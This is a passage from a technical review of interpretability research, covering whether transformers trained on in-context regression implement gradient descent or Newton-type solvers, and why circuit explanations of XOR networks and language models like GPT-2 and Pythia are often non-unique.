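The failure to transfer between seeds is harder to interpret. The search adjusts 60 numbers (three examples with 20 features each), with no limit on their size, to hit a single target. It can therefore exploit small approximation errors peculiar to one network, so two networks that run the same algorithm with different errors could fail to share attacks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the networks learned different algorithms or different versions of the same one. One would also expect the asymmetry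 with least squares if the transformers approximate least squares on familiar prompts and depart from it elsewhere.

Their retraining experiment gives clearer evidence. They took 8-layer networks already trained for 500,000 steps and trained them for another 100,000 on attacked prompts. The networks became much harder to hijack through altered x vectors, and lost little accuracy on ordinary prompts. Training against three altered examples also protected them against seven. Least squares is about as easy to hijack as an ordinary transformer, so the retrained networks must differ from it on attacked prompts. Good accuracy on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't determine even which estimator a network computes on unusual ones.

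### Numerical precision

Each solver also implies a limit on how accurate the answers can become. In 32-bit arithmetic, gradient descent can keep improving until its squared error is around 10⁻¹⁴. The transformers stopped improving near 10⁻⁸, so Liu and colleagues concluded that transformers don't learn standard algorithms such as gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Gradient descent and Newton iteration need only three basic operations: copying between positions, applying linear maps and multiplying one entry by another. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to a squared error of 10⁻⁸. Even eight-layer transformers reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication, and wider layers or more attention heads helped little. They also proved that a single softmax attention layer with one head can't square its inputs exactly.

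This rules out exact gradient descent, but a network that performs gradient steps with inaccurate multiplications would stall in the same way. If each step halves the existing error and adds a new error of 10⁻⁴, the total levels off at 2 × 10⁻⁴, a squared error of 4 × 10⁻⁸, however many layers follow.

The training method can also keep a network from reaching the precision its architecture allows. Liu and colleagues tested a variant of BaseConv, a network design that uses convolutions and multiplications instead of softmax attention. With weights set by hand, it ran gradient descent to a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors did not accumulate noticeably even over 100 layers. When they trained it end to end on regression, it did as poorly as the transformers.

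They then simplified the task by training networks to output one gradient instead of the final answer. They adjusted the learning rate according to how well gradients from different batches agreed, and averaged successive updates. Two networks with three layers, one using BaseConv and the other linear attention, reached an error of about 10⁻¹³. When applied repeatedly, these networks solved regression problems with an error 100,000 times smaller than that of the best transformers.

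On training problems, these two networks had learned to match a single gradient step almost as precisely as 32-bit arithmetic allows, but this did not determine how they behaved on unfamiliar problems. With larger regression targets, BaseConv's loss of accuracy was 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. The linear-attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged.

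### Kernel ridge regression and Richardson iteration

The same difficulty arises when the target function is nonlinear. Kernel ridge regression predicts Σᵢ wᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K measures how close two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2v²), which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. The weights, one per example, solve (K + λI)w = y, where K also denotes the matrix of kernel values between examples. If the true function comes from a Gaussian process with this kernel, and λ equals the noise variance, the method is Bayes-optimal, so a well-trained network should match it for the same reason as before.

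Richardson iteration solves the equation by repeating

w ← w + η(y − (K + λI)w).

This is a gradient step with K + λI in place of S and y in place of b. The preconditioned version divides each entry of the correction by the sum of the corresponding row of K.

*Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that softmax attention performs this division. If the attention score between two examples is −‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2v², softmax exponentiates it to get the kernel value, then divides by the row sum. The paper uses this to construct a transformer with two blocks per iteration and five more for setup and readout.

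They also trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers for 500,000 steps on prompts of 40 examples with 5 features each. They fitted a linear readout to each layer and used 200 new inputs per prompt to recover the induced weights, here one per example. Both the prediction errors and the induced weights were closer to those of exact kernel ridge regression at deeper layers.

Several controls support this result:

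- Networks with random weights had a weight similarity near zero at every depth, even when Yan and colleagues fitted new readouts to them. The similarity must therefore come from training, which the comparisons with Newton iteration had not established in this way.
- The network's own output layer, applied to the intermediate layers, gave a similar trend to the fitted readouts.
- Replacing the Gaussian kernel in the reference method with another kernel, the arc-cosine kernel, lowered the similarity, which then declined in the later layers instead of rising.

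The controls identify the estimator, including its kernel, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between solvers. Yan and colleagues compared the network with plain Richardson iteration, preconditioned Richardson iteration, conjugate gradient, gradient descent on the penalised error, and Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. After step matching, similarity generally rose with depth for all five methods, and their late-layer scores were close. Yan and colleagues note that this is expected of methods with a common endpoint and does not identify the algorithm.

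The matched step counts don't help choose between the two Richardson methods either, because they converge at nearly the same rate here. The row-sum preconditioner makes one step size usable for prompts of different lengths, but it doesn't speed up convergence. The argument for the preconditioner is that it resembles softmax attention, which shows only that the architecture is suited to implementing it.

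The construction also needs more depth than the trained networks have. Twelve blocks allow three iterations. Three plain Richardson iterations, at any stable step size, recover at most 6% of the solution in a direction whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of the largest, and a Gaussian kernel matrix typically has many such directions. The trained networks come close to the error of the exact method, so they are unlikely to be running this construction without modification.

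### Looking for a solver's stored quantities

Newton iteration stores the matrix M, while gradient descent stores only a weight vector, so an experimenter could try to tell them apart by looking for M or a weight vector in the hidden states.

Akyürek and colleagues took a first step in this direction by training probes, which are small auxiliary models, on networks that had learned problems with four features. The probes tried to recover the vector b = Xᵀy and the least-squares weights from each layer. They recovered b well from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the network does not store these quantities in the simple form that the constructions use. As a control, they also trained a network on prompts in which every true weight was 1, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes on that network had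 much larger errors.

The control makes it unlikely that the probes computed b and the weights entirely by themselves, without reading them from the transformer's activations. But every solver considered here uses b and moves towards the least-squares weights, so finding b in earlier layers than the weights doesn't favour any of them. A probe for the inverse matrix would be more informative, but Akyürek and colleagues did not train one.

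Their results on width give indirect evidence on this question. Networks with hidden states of 16 numbers came close to ridge, but the inverse matrix for 8 features is symmetric and has 36 distinct entries, so these networks are unlikely to have kept all of it at a single position. They could still have spread it over the prompt, as in the construction by Fu and colleagues.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports the nearest published test. The networks predicted the next vector in sequences where, in the simplest case, each vector is a fixed matrix times the previous one. To predict well, a network has to estimate that matrix by regression. Linear probes recovered the product of the inverse of the regularised S and the current input, with accuracy that improved over the layers. Plain gradient descent never computes this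 product, so the result is evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks. However, Newton's M, the input transformations of GD++ and a truncated Neumann series can all eventually produce the same product.

No published study appears to have probed a trained regression transformer for the matrix M or intervened on M. Fu and colleagues compared predictions and induced weights, and Giannou and colleagues compared predictions and losses. Trained networks can still be checked against the construction by Fu and colleagues, which sets up M in its first three layers and forms a prediction only in its last five. A linear readout finds a usable prediction in the middle layers of the trained networks, so if they hold M at all, they must also keep a running prediction.

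An experimenter could go further by replacing all the answers partway through the computation. This would affect the two algorithms differently, because M in Newton iteration depends only on the x vectors, while the weights in gradient descent depend on the answers from the first step. In a direction where S has eigenvalue 0.1, with a step size of 1 and Newton iteration starting from M = I, sixteen gradient steps and four Newton iterations both recover 0.815 of the solution. If the answers change after eight gradient steps, the final weights contain 0.570 of the new solution and 0.245 of the old one. If they change after the third Newton iteration, which is the equivalent point, the final weights contain 0.815 of the new solution and none of the old one.

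The two solvers would thus give different results after the swap, even though their predictions were identical before it. To run this test on a trained transformer, the experimenter would have to find every place where the network stores the answers, because a missed copy could leave traces of the old solution whichever solver the network uses.

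## Every explanation of a small network that computes XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer can check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even a standard based on interventions almost always left more than one explanation.

The main network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, there are 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which to keep.

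### Two search orders

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for finding an explanation. The one they call "where-then-what" first locates circuits with zero circuit error, then interprets each circuit by labelling every unit's activations as 0 or 1. A labelling is consistent if each unit's label is always determined by the labels of the units feeding into it. Under a consistent labelling, each unit acts as a logic gate, so the whole circuit can be written as a logical formula.

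The other strategy, "what-then-where", begins with an algorithm, such as a particular formula for XOR. It then searches for units that could represent the formula's intermediate results, tests each assignment with interchange interventions, and accepts only those with an IIA of 1. Both searches require perfect scores, so lenient thresholds can't be the reason that several explanations pass.

### How two formulas can both pass

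With inputs A and B, two common formulas for XOR are:

- The either-not-both formula: (A or B) and not (A and B).
- The two-case formula: (A and not B) or (B and not A).

A single circuit can support both. Suppose that two units in the second hidden layer, u and v, have these activations and that the output is (u + v − 1)/2:

| Input (A, B) | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
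| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, u computes "A or B", v computes "not (A and B)", and the output is true when u and v are both true. This is the either-not-both formula. It is also consistent to count only an activation of 2 as true. Then u computes "A and not B", v computes "B and not A", and the output is true when either u or v is true, which is the two-case formula.

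Swaps can reveal a problem even when the labels are consistent. Running the network on each of the four inputs, with u copied from each of the four in turn, gives 16 results. Suppose an output above 0.6 counts as true. The two-case formula then predicts 14 of the 16 results correctly, and the either-not-both formula predicts 12. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, the scores are reversed, although the network still computes XOR. Requiring an IIA of 1 would therefore rule out both readings of u and v.

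But two formulas can both reach an IIA of 1 in the same network. In the next example, each unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The first hidden layer computes p from A − B, q from B − A, and r from A + B − 1. The second computes s = p + q + r and t = 1 − r, and the output is s + t − 1.

| Input (A, B) | p | q | r | s | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
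| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two-case formula fits the first layer because swapping p or q between inputs makes the output p + q, which is above zero exactly when at least one of them is 1. The either-not-both formula fits the second layer because swapping s or t makes the output 1 when s and t are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Each formula predicts the output after every swap of its own variables.

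But the two accounts can't simply be joined into one longer chain of logic gates. If we run the network on (1, 1) and copy in p from its run on (1, 0), then p = 1 and r = 1, so s = 2, t = 0 and the output is 1. A chain of gates in which s means "p or q or r" and t means "not r" would give "true and false", which is false. The chain fails because s holds a sum, and swapping s or t alone never sets s to 2.

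### The counts

In the network with three units per layer, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. For the what-then-where search, they tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, which assign no more units to the algorithm's variables than necessary.

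As the hidden layers grow from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rises from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rises from 8 to 3,700. Larger networks inevitably have more candidate explanations, because the number of connections rises from 10 to 40 and the number of ways to select among them rises from about a thousand to about a trillion. The number of perfect explanations could still have stayed at one, but fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

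Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts. One plausible reason is that a network with more to compute has fewer units left for redundant routes. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* supports this with further experiments on small networks and logical functions. Simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits, and larger hidden layers led to more equivalent circuits. Two training methods meant to make networks sparser, a penalty on the size of the weights and orthogonalization, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, so designers can't rely on sparsity to produce a network with a single explanation.

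Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits. The problem is therefore not limited to logic gates, although this partial search does not give the total for the whole network. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

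### How many of the explanations conflict

The totals overstate the number of different ideas about how the network works. A hidden unit that computes "A or B" also computes "neither A nor B" if we reverse the labels 0 and 1, and the next gate can compensate. With six hidden units, reversing labels can produce up to 2⁶ = 64 versions of one interpretation. If the count includes all of them, the average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit falls to as few as 8.4, which is still well above one.

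Two gates can also differ only on input combinations that never occur. In the network with units p to t, p and q are never both 1 on an ordinary input, so the last step of the two-case formula could be "or" or "exactly one of". Unlike reversed labels, this is a real difference. Copying p from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) makes both units 1 and the output 2, which fits "or" but not "exactly one of". Consistent labelling can't detect the difference because it uses only ordinary runs.

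Some of the 159 mappings may be compatible too. If a unit in the first layer computes an intermediate result and a unit in the second layer passes it on, an experimenter can swap the result at either unit with the same effect. Two mappings that place the result in different units would then describe successive stages of one process. They would be incompatible under the definition of Méloux and colleagues, even though they describe the same computation.

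*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly argues that whole circuits with different structures can be functionally interchangeable. Such circuits conflict if each is presented as the only place where the network produces the behaviour, but not if each is presented as one of several sufficient to produce it.

The count of circuits also depends on sparsity, the share of connections that a circuit leaves out. Méloux and colleagues set a minimum sparsity because without one, the full network would count as a perfect circuit, and so would many circuits that duplicate a smaller one except for extra connections that don't affect the output. Raising the minimum can only lower the count, and most of the circuits it removes may be such duplicates.

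It can also remove a real alternative. In the network with units p to t, r raises s and lowers t by the same amount. These effects cancel in the output, so we can delete r and its four connections without changing the output for any of the four inputs. In the smaller circuit, s already computes XOR and t is always 1, so the either-not-both formula no longer fits those units. A strict enough cut-off would leave only the two-case formula, even though the either-not-both formula predicts the result of every swap of s and t in the full network.

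### Choosing the simplest explanation

Many incompatible circuits remain even among those selected for both accuracy and minimality, so choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, does not settle which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, gives an example in which no rule based on simplicity could pick one circuit over another. A network copies its single input to two units and outputs true if either unit is true. Each unit forms a perfect circuit by itself. The two circuits are equally small, and renaming the units turns one into the other.

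Interventions can distinguish the circuits in this example. If the experimenter sets one unit to true while the input is false, the network outputs true, but a circuit containing only the other unit predicts false. Only the circuit with both units predicts the output correctly under all such interventions, and a search for the smallest circuit would have discarded it.

"Smallest" also has more than one definition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. In one of its examples, removing any single part of a three-part circuit makes it fail, yet removing two particular parts together leaves a one-part circuit that works. A search that removes one part at a time would stop at three parts, while a search over all subsets would find the one-part circuit.

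*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of non-uniqueness that call for different remedies. Sometimes the set of allowed explanations is so flexible that many of them fit, and restricting the set helps. In other cases the network has several sufficient pathways, and the experimenter needs more varied interventions. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, but in a larger network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

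### More tests on a smaller network

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong applied increasingly demanding tests to a network with two hidden layers of two units each. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* first replicates the result of Méloux and colleagues. Several sets of units computed XOR perfectly, and some circuits used the same units and had the same number of connections but linked the units differently.

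Further tests compared the circuits with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10). These tests did not distinguish between the two best circuits. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, they distinguished between the leading circuits but ranked them inconsistently, because one circuit was more robust to noise and another generalised better to unusual inputs.

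*Poking and Editing the Circuits* then changed the activations of individual units. When the new values were within the normal range, one of the two leading circuits tracked the full network slightly better than the other. Extreme values in units outside either circuit disrupted the output, so the excluded units still mattered even though the circuits were perfect on all four ordinary inputs.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* copied activations between runs, both for the units inside a circuit and for those outside it. Several circuits got perfect scores for restoring or disrupting the output when the inside units' activations were copied. One set of units scored higher than the others only when the test measured the effect of the outside units. But versions of this circuit with the same units and different connections all received the same score, because the test copies the activations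 of units.

These results favour interventions over observation and are consistent with the two-unit example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, but they come from a tiny network in which the experimenters could list every circuit beforehand. A ranking based on a handful of scores is also weaker than a proof that only one explanation remains.

### Whether uniqueness is needed

Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the evidence supports a rival equally well. Usually the evidence is limited because scientists can't observe or manipulate everything. In the XOR network, every weight is known and a computer can calculate the effect of any intervention, but it is still undetermined which simplified description counts as the network's algorithm. The answer depends on the standards an explanation has to meet, and the usual standards aren't enough to single one out.

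Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this is a defect. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the network will do or help people control it, so several explanations may be equally good. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the recent movement towards such pragmatic interpretability, which judges research by measurable results, still needs causal analysis to establish when success on one test will carry over to another.

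Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. They conclude that evidence identifies a class of explanations that are indistinguishable under the interactions performed so far, rather than one true explanation. For the pragmatist, the risk is that a future use of the network will expose a difference that earlier tests missed. For example, the circuits in the almost noise-free network from the LessWrong series agreed on the four ordinary inputs but behaved very differently on other inputs.

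Explanatory pluralism is the view that one system can have several correct explanations because people ask different questions about it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this but adds that once researchers have specified the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error, which explanation fits best is an objective matter, though there may not be a single best one. Pluralism doesn't fully account for the XOR results, because thousands of those explanations answer the same question and pass the same tests.

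Méloux and colleagues also draw a comparison with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are both accepted descriptions of the same systems. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian method starts from kinetic energy minus potential energy and derives the equation m·a = −kx, where a is the acceleration and x the displacement. The Hamiltonian method starts from the total energy, written in terms of position and momentum p, and derives that velocity equals p/m and that p changes at the rate −kx. Combining these gives m·a = −kx again, and physicists don't treat having two descriptions as a gap in their understanding of the spring.

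The comparison works well for interpretations that differ only in reversed labels, but less well for those that predict different results for some intervention. The two formulations of mechanics translate into each other and predict the same result if someone changes the spring or pushes the mass. The two readings of u and v predict different results for 6 of the 16 swaps. Likewise, gradient descent and Newton iteration can give identical predictions at matched steps, yet respond differently if someone replaces the answers halfway through.

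Another view is that explanations should provide understanding, and that an explanation can't do so if an incompatible one is equally well supported. Méloux and colleagues accept that non-identifiability is a problem for anyone who expects interpretability to provide understanding, and suggest stricter criteria or several complementary ones. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, identifiability is also more important for realists, who believe that the network implements one true algorithm, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

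Most purposes don't require a unique explanation. If all the surviving explanations predict the same result for a planned change to the network, an engineer can rely on that prediction without choosing between them, but picking one arbitrarily is unsafe when they disagree. This favours reporting the whole set of surviving explanations, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves towards this with a method that aims to recover the family of minimal circuits instead of a single one. But listing the explanations doesn't provide the understanding that the realist wants, and a list of 910,000 would be of little use to anyone.

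### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to determine which algorithm it is. They call this property interpretive equivalence. They consider two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because they compare whole sets of implementations, they don't have to choose a single circuit or formula.

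Their procedure approximates these sets by sampling:

1. For each of the two networks, make a variant by changing components that do not contribute to the behaviour. The variant should have the same explanation as the original.
2. Measure how well a linear function can convert the hidden states of one network into those of another, in both directions.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
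4. Repeat with new variants and convert the results into a score called congruity.

If the two networks share an explanation, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and congruity is near 1. Congruity is 0 if the variant is always closer, and 0.2 if it is closer in 90% of comparisons.

Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built each into a transformer by hand. They then generated 100 variants of each, all with at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm and low between networks with different ones. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also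 reflects how closely related two algorithms are.

They also measured congruity between language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But two of the smaller Pythia models had higher scores with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

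The method does not fully remove non-identifiability. To make variants of a trained network, a researcher must first decide which components are irrelevant to the behaviour. In the language-model experiment, Sun and Toneva based this decision on published circuits. If several circuits are equally good, choosing a different one could produce different variants and perhaps a different score. In the network with units p to t, a researcher who accepted the smaller circuit would treat r as irrelevant and change it freely, while one who accepted the either-not-both formula would not.

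Their theorems show that similar hidden states imply equivalent explanations, up to error terms. This guarantee becomes weak when an explanation is so coarse that very different networks can implement it, as with "computes XOR" and "computes least squares". A more detailed explanation has fewer implementations, which makes the comparison more informative.

A researcher could try the same approach on regression transformers. They could build one network that runs gradient descent and another that runs Newton iteration, generate variants of both, and measure their congruity with a trained network. If only one scored high, that would be evidence about the trained network's procedure, which layerwise predictions can't provide. If both scored low, that would suggest the trained network uses neither, but it wouldn't show what the network does instead.

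## Competing circuits in pretrained language models

Competing explanations of the kind found in XOR networks also appear in pretrained language models. Studies from 2026 report them both among small groups of neurons and among whole circuits, but their findings differ on whether the competing circuits do the same thing.

### Redundancy and ambiguity

Competing explanations can arise because the network is redundant, with several parts that can each perform the same computation, or because the method is ambiguous and can describe a single mechanism in several ways. A better method would resolve the ambiguity, but it wouldn't remove the redundancy.

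*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found redundancy in GPT-2 in the form of backup attention heads. These stay largely inactive until an experimenter disables the main heads, and then take over. The newer studies test whether alternative circuits also exist during normal operation.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the group matters, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other group would have the same effect. Yavuz then tested every subset of 12-neuron groups in smaller models, which was feasible because each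 group has only 4,096 subsets.

The questions take two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba (the bridge) and then from Simba to Scar (the answer). Yavuz ran each model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied neuron activations from that run into the run on the full question. For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose patching most favoured the bridge over the answer. The answer "flips" if the model then scores the bridge above the answer.

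The margin is the gap between the two scores before patching, so an effect of 1 in the table removes the whole margin.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Neurons in the smallest flipping subset, range (median) | 1–6 (4) | 1–8 (2) | 1–7 (2) |
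| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Median effect on the group's own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect on other questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Patching the full group of neurons flipped the answer in 28 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, patching either of two separate parts of the group was enough to flip the answer.

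Adding up the neurons' individual effects explains much of this pattern. Suppose patching any one of four neurons lowers the margin by 1.1. If the margin is 2, patching any two flips the answer, so the group contains two separate flipping pairs and looks redundant. If the margin is 4, the same neurons look indispensable because flipping the answer requires patching all four. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, and that separate flipping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is exploratory.

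The study therefore shows only limited redundancy in the network. Patching either subset can change the answer, but this doesn't mean either can produce the correct answer without the other. If one subset could keep the answer at "Scar" by itself, patching the other wouldn't flip it. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets only by their scores, without checking the text the model generated. In the Lion King example, the four subsets that Yavuz did check in Qwen all shared the same two neurons.

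The groups worked almost equally well on rephrased questions, and the ranking of all subsets by effect correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with the original ranking. The same neurons had little effect on other questions, even when patched with activations from the matching simpler question. This suggests that each group is specific to its question, but not that it stores only the bridge. Patching a group with activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the answer.

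A separate experiment shows that a random-neuron control can be misleading. On ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero in Qwen3-0.6B lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The margin depended on those neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

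### Whole circuits with little overlap

Indirect object identification is the usual test case for whole circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The parts of a circuit are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge carries the output of one part to a later one. The 12-layer GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

Chen and colleagues searched for a small set of edges that performs this task when all other edges are set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the correct name every time. However, they shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of all the edges used by either. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

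Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are present and active during normal operation, but their own removal test makes this less certain. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced its accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance for a choice between two names, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. If the circuits were independent, the remaining one would have kept accuracy higher. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

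Overlap also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6% when they only had to choose the right name and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. More circuits meet a looser standard, as one would expect if some of the variety comes from the method.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges that gets 86.7% of the names right. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The edges form a chain from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output. Removing one edge already breaks this chain, so the edges must also matter through other routes for the second removal to do so much more damage.

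*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence against a complete backup circuit. The study removed the circuit it had found for the concept of animacy, then ran the same search on what remained. In all four models tested, the second search found almost nothing that reproduced the behaviour. There could still be a backup that is spread over many edges or that a different search objective would reveal.

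*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the clearest case for ambiguity. It studies a task in which models copy a word from an earlier sequence when the start of that sequence reappears. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the words were and which prompts the search used. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same word frequency. Yet circuits were about as accurate on prompts used to extract other circuits as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

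In the four larger models, the edges found under at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy. The remaining edges varied from one search to the next. The study attributes this variation to small-scale redundancy. Where the network has interchangeable connections, the search keeps some and discards others, and slight differences in the prompts can change which ones it keeps. Even small-scale redundancy can therefore make the search results very ambiguous.

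A positive control supports this reading. The study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same tests found both the structural and the functional difference, so they can detect distinct mechanisms when these exist.

### Seven defensible choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and this documentation would have little value if it depended on the analyst's settings. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, taking each option from a published implementation.

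A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement giving the layers that contained most of it (early, middle or late) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate, which is the proportion of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements, was 73.2% overall. The table shows how far it falls when all analysts make the same choice on one point.

| Choice | What it settles | Options | Flip rate when fixed |
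|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | What replaces the signal on removed edges | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | What the search uses to rank edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | How strict a standard the circuit must meet | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption | Which altered prompts supply replacement signals | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which version of the prompts to use | 2 | 72.3% |
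| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven discovery objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Just over half of these yielded no circuit that met the threshold, so the results come from the other 7,561. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, was that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers, and the next, with 28.5%, was that it occurs in late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

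Circuit size accounts for much of this variation. About a third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if all the edges of a 10-edge circuit appear in a 10,000-edge circuit, they make up only 0.1% of the larger one. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits of the same sizes. The rate was between 34% and 58% for circuits of up to 2,000 edges, but zero for the two largest sizes, whose circuits always gave the same statement. The 27.5% average is a fairer measure of disagreement than the headline figure, but it is still too high for a regulator to rely on a single analysis.

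Mahale also argues that the circuits are distinct mechanisms, because they succeed on different prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Knowing that one circuit got a prompt right therefore barely helped predict whether another would. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, contrary to the finding of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

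The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. Their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%. If the test is a choice between two names, 51% is about chance, and two circuits performing at chance have no working mechanism to share. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the accurate circuits, which is better evidence for Mahale's view, although accurate circuits make few errors to compare.

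*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. This isn't strong evidence that the circuits are interchangeable. With average accuracies between 88% and 96%, they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The better evidence is that the circuits work on each other's prompts and that internal states could be swapped between word frequencies.

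Mahale searched for circuits with methods that rank edges by estimated importance, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly used a method that removes edges step by step and checks the output each time. With a ranking method at the same circuit sizes, the latter study found accuracy of 2% to 15% in the four larger models.

Mahale's results therefore show that the stated conclusion depends on the settings, but they don't establish redundancy, which would require each circuit to carry out the computation. They also don't rule out that the accurate circuits describe one mechanism. The results cover one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a Pythia model.

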